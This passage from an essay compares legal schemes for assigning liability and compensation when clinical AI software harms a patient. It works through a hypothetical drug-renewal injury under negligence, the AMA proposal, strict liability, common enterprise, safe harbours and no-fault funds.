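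The principle is clearest for the doctor named on the woman's renewal, who could have done nothing to prevent it. It is less clear for the health system, which could have connected the laboratory, and the developer, which could have made the software refuse to renew spironolactone without a recent result. The developer's change would have protected every customer's patients, but only the health system knew that it had left its own patients without the check. A court would probably have to divide the damages between them.

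This proposal would benefit the AMA's members and could leave patients worse off if legislators adopted only the part that protects doctors. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case over a death involving a heart screening tool, in which the developer wasn't liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a law protected the doctor and a licence protected the developer, the woman could sue only the health system. A law that protects doctors should therefore also make it easier for patients to claim against someone else.

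Contracts could also undo the framework. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets the indemnification clauses in AI suppliers' contracts. Such a clause can require the customer to repay the supplier for any claim, so the health system might pay the whole $600,000 even if a court blamed the developer for half.

Other groups also favour rules that would burden them less. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their own systems' performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The AMA has also adopted a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician (AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). That policy is hard to reconcile with the Utah arrangement, where a licensed doctor's name can appear on a renewal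 even if the doctor didn't make the decision.

### Dividing responsibility by the AI's role

A proposal published in *Nature* in July 2026 would divide responsibility according to how large a part the AI played in a decision. The clinician would bear most of the responsibility when the AI only informed the decision, and the developer's share would grow as the AI did more.

A hypothetical version might assign the developer 20% of the responsibility when software gathers information, 50% when it proposes a renewal that a doctor approves, and 90% when it acts alone. In the woman's case, the developer would then owe $540,000. Patients and insurers would know roughly how responsibility would be divided before anything went wrong, and a doctor wouldn't pay for a decision made entirely by software.

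But the size of the AI's role doesn't show who made the mistake. The software acted alone in the woman's case, yet it lacked the test result because the health system hadn't connected the laboratory. Fixed shares would charge the developer the same amount whether or not the health system had caused the problem.

They would also reward a developer for adding a doctor who does very little. If a doctor had clicked "approve" on the woman's renewal after five seconds, the developer's bill would fall from $540,000 to $300,000, and she would have been no safer. Any such rule would need to take into account whether the doctor had the time and information to make a real decision.

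### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under the EU's strict liability rules, the patient still has to prove a defect. A stronger version for autonomous systems would require the patient to prove only that the output was wrong and that it caused the harm. The woman would have to show that the software should not have renewed her drug and that the renewal led to her injury.

Provider groups have lobbied to make developers responsible for their products, which would reduce providers' costs. Digital Diagnostics has taken on some of the risk by insuring itself, perhaps because this makes its product easier to sell to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts across the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He added that you can't just hold the end user responsible.

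Developers can fairly object that strict liability may penalise a system that is safer than doctors. Suppose doctors cause 15 serious injuries per million renewals, and AI causes 10. Each injury costs $600,000, and one in five patients injured by a doctor proves negligence.

| Per million renewals | Doctors, under negligence | AI, under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injuries | 15 | 10 |
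| Total cost of the injuries | $9 million | $6 million |
| Paid to patients | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| Left for patients to bear | $7.2 million | Nothing |

The AI causes less harm, but its developer pays more than three times as much compensation. A developer facing that bill might raise its prices or stay out of the market, and doctors would then injure more patients. Patients reply that negligence law looks cheaper only because most of the injured pay for their own injuries. In this example, strict liability would add $6 to the cost of each renewal, which seems affordable compared with the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit with a doctor.

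Compulsory insurance makes either kind of liability more useful, since a small company may not have $600,000 to pay. Its effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets premiums. If every developer is charged the same premium, a developer saves nothing by fixing its software. A careful insurer could charge more for software that renews drugs without seeing blood results, and it might well notice that risk before a regulator did.

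### Liability as a common enterprise

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, the 2022 law article, proposes treating doctors, hospitals and the manufacturer as a single enterprise when a clinical AI system harms a patient. The woman would have to prove that the enterprise harmed her, but not whether the developer or the health system was mainly at fault for the missing laboratory connection. The members would then divide the $600,000 among themselves.

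This would also help when a developer's weak model and a hospital's high threshold cause a missed page only in combination, because neither could avoid paying the family by saying that its own part made no difference. Members would also have reasons to check on one another. For example, a health system that might have to pay for a developer's mistakes would have good reason to require access to the software's logs before buying it.

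The scheme is hardest on a member who had little control. The doctor named on the woman's renewal would belong to the enterprise along with the two organisations that made the decisions. If the members shared the cost equally, the doctor would owe $200,000 for a case they never saw. Legislators could limit the enterprise to organisations, or divide the cost according to how much control each member had. The second option would bring back the argument over who controlled what, but the patient would already have been paid.

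### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from liability or punishment if they follow a set standard. Utah's promise not to discipline the named prescriber is a narrow example, because it applies only to the licensing division and patients can still sue. The AMA's proposed protection for doctors who use AI as intended would go further and cover lawsuits.

Safe harbours appeal to anyone who would qualify for one. They also benefit the public, because a developer is more likely to test its software on different groups of patients if testing brings legal protection. A clear standard also costs less to follow than a vague duty to be reasonable, particularly for a small clinic.

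The protection is only as good as the standard. If the standard is to review 5% of renewals, a developer has no legal reason to review 10%, even after it discovers that its software's errors are rare and dangerous. If the standard in the woman's case had required software to ask about blood tests but not to see the results, the developer and the health system would both have complied, and she might receive no compensation.

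Legislators could reduce this problem by withdrawing protection from anyone who knew of a danger that the standard didn't cover, or who failed to keep the required logs. They would also need another source of compensation for patients injured by people who followed the rules.

### No-fault compensation

El‐Sayed and colleagues, some of whom work at NHS hospitals, suggest that the most sustainable approach to AI may be either shared accountability or no-fault schemes like those in Sweden and New Zealand. No-fault compensation would benefit doctors and developers, who would face fewer lawsuits, and patients who can't afford a long case.

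The woman would have to show that the renewal injured her, but she wouldn't need the developer's test results or an expert on software design. Other patients could still fail to prove causation. Someone whose cancer an AI missed would have to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm the cancer would have caused anyway, which is no easier in a claim to a fund than in court.

A compensation scheme for AI injuries alone would treat similar patients differently. If a doctor rather than an AI had renewed the drug without checking the test result, the woman would have to sue for negligence. Covering all injuries from medical treatment, as New Zealand does, would be fairer, but it would be a far larger reform than most people debating AI have in mind.

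No-fault payment can also weaken the incentive to prevent repeat errors. Suppose two developers each process a million renewals a year. One causes 2 serious injuries and the other 18, and together these injuries cost $12 million. A flat charge would be $6 per renewal for both developers. If each paid for the injuries from its own product, the safer one would pay $1.20 per renewal and the other $10.80. Charging them separately keeps the incentive, but the fund has to find out which product was involved in each injury.

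### The same renewal under each scheme

The table assumes that the woman can prove the renewal caused her injury.

| Scheme | Who pays the $600,000 | What else she must prove | Who gains a reason to prevent a repeat | Must anyone explain the error to her? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | Whichever party she proves was careless | Carelessness by that party | A party that expects to lose | Only as far as the lawsuit requires |
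| AMA proposal | Developer, health system or both | Probably which of them should have prevented it | Developer and health system | Not unless the law adds a duty |
| Shares based on the AI's role | Mostly the developer | How much the AI did | Mostly the developer | Not necessarily |
| Strict developer liability | Developer or its insurer | That the output was wrong, or the product defective | Developer, if its premium reflects its record | Not necessarily |
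| Common enterprise | All members, in shares they settle later | That the enterprise's system harmed her | All members, though some may rely on others | Not necessarily |
| Safe harbour | Nobody, if everyone met the standard | That someone broke the standard | Anyone at risk of losing protection | Only if the standard requires it |
| No-fault scheme | The fund | That her injury qualifies | Depends on who finances the fund | No, unless a separate process does so |

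None of these schemes guarantees the woman an explanation. A lawsuit can force the parties to disclose documents, but it may end in a confidential settlement. Strict liability may reduce what she learns, because a developer that has to pay regardless of fault can do so without examining what happened.

### Compensation without an explanation

The problem is clearest in the no-fault scheme. The fund could accept that the renewal injured the woman and pay her $600,000 within months, without having to find out that the software had no access to laboratory results. The software would then go on renewing spironolactone for the health system's other patients without data on their potassium levels.

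A no-fault scheme would need more rules to provide accountability as well as money. The developer and the health system would have to preserve the logs, settings and software version as soon as either learned of the injury. An investigator independent of both would need the power to obtain these records, including from any company that supplied the underlying model. The woman should receive, within a fixed time, a written account of what happened in language she or her family can understand, even if some causes remain uncertain.

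In response to the findings, the health system should also search for other patients who had renewals without a blood result, and the developer should warn its other customers. The investigator could then check whether they had done so. New Zealand already separates these jobs to some extent. One public body compensates injured patients, and another, the Health and Disability Commissioner, deals with complaints about care.

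Utah's pilot has some of the necessary parts, including logs and reports of harmful outcomes. But those reports go to the state, and the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to explain an error to the patient. Utah could add that duty without changing who pays.

Investigations cost money, so a fund might examine every death and serious injury but only a sample of minor cases. It might get more cooperation than a court would, because a developer that isn't facing a lawsuit has less reason to withhold its logs. But that developer may also be less motivated to search them for other injured patients, so the law would have to require the search and charge developers more if their products keep causing harm.
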